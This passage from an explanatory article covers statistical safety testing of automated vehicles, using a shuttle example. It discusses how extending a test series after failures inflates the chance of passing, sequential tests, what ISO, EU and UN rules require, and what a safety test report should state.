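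Deciding when to stop testing can also distort the result. Suppose a developer plans 1,200 tests and will accept the shuttle if none fails. After one failure, the developer extends the series to 1,900 tests, which would be enough if one failure had been allowed from the start, and after a second failure, to 2,520. A shuttle with a failure probability of exactly 0.0025 has a 5% chance of passing the original plan, but about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three stages.

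Betschinske and colleagues warn against such extensions and describe sequential tests, which allow repeated checks. A sequential test compares two possible failure rates and stops when the results clearly favour one. Both rates must be at or below the target failure rate to limit the chance of accepting an unsafe system. Betschinske and colleagues found that an earlier proposal for driver-assistance systems did not meet this condition.

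Before collecting data, the developer should write down the target, the confidence level, the list of conditions, the source and dates of the log, any priors and the reasons for them, the number of tests, and what will happen after a failure. An independent assessor should keep a dated copy. If the developer later finds a good reason to change the plan, they should report the results of both the original and the revised calculation.

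### What standards and regulations ask for

Current standards and rules call for developers to justify how they test, but let them choose many of the numbers. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, defines data as representative if its distribution corresponds to the environment of interest and is free of bias. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that the specification requires coverage of a well-defined operational domain, but leaves the boundaries between conditions to more specific standards or expert judgement. These boundaries can determine the result, as the shuttle's wet trips show.

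According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires tests to cover enough of the situations a system could reasonably meet, but sets no confidence level. They say that the standard's example uses 67% confidence and that 99% would require 4.6 times the driving distance, but that factor is correct for an increase from about 63%, not 67%. At 63% confidence in its tests, the shuttle's worst-case bound would be 0.0013, and the developer could accept it immediately.

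The same standard includes a calculation much like the one for the shuttle. It multiplies how often a triggering situation occurs by the probability that the system fails in that situation, and combines the confidence levels of the two estimates using the rule that gave the shuttle's 92.5%.

Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which covers the safety of automated driving systems. According to the draft, it is appropriate to test level 3 systems, which let drivers take their attention off the road, over about as much real-world driving as current level 2 systems, which drivers must supervise. Betschinske and colleagues point out that calculating the distance for higher levels of automation in the same way as for level 2 would give an impractically long distance. Testing higher levels over a similar distance to level 2 would therefore not provide comparable statistical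 evidence that they achieve the much lower accident rates they need.

The European Union's 2022 regulation is more specific. Manufacturers must define their own acceptance criteria, and a footnote suggests at most one death per ten million hours of operation but gives no confidence level. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, equivalent to 1,000 vehicles running day and night for more than three years. Manufacturers must also describe the uncertainty of their results, and the approval authority may assess them by setting minimum coverage thresholds.

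The regulation also requires evidence that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The requirement for each scenario could be much harder to meet. If the shuttle had to meet its target on wet nights alone, the developer would need about 1,200 wet-night tests instead of 40. The actual limit might be less strict, because manual driving is also likely to be more dangerous on wet nights.

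The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), it added provisions for automated valet parking and removed limits on the number of vehicles, so manufacturers can produce such systems in large series.

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). One of the texts, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

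The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting record published by GlobalAutoRegs. Foretellix, which sells coverage software, quotes the main requirements in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Manufacturers must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they use to show reasonable coverage of the design domain and its boundaries.

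The shuttle's suite covers all four of its conditions, but it may not be representative, because their proportions may not match real use. A proposal in the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) comes closer to a statistical requirement, but only for test participants. They should reflect the range of expected users and other road users, and the proposal would encourage manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants. In November 2026, GRVA (2026), the UN working party on automated vehicles, submitted broader guidance on applying the rules and on the evidence manufacturers should provide.

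### What a report should state

A reader should be able to repeat the calculation and see which assumptions the decision depends on. A report on a safety test should therefore state:

- the target, the confidence level and the decision rule, with the date on which the developer fixed them;
- the operating conditions, with the number of tests and failures in each;
- where the operational log came from, when it was recorded, how often each condition occurred, and whether the trips were independent;
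- the method behind each interval, whether it includes sampling error, and any priors with the reasons for them;
- the bound with a matching test mix and the bound with an uncertain profile;
- the condition that determines the worst case, and the highest share of it at which the system still meets the target;
- any changes to the plan, including extra tests and different lists of conditions;
- the restrictions on use, and the changes in use or software that would require a new assessment.
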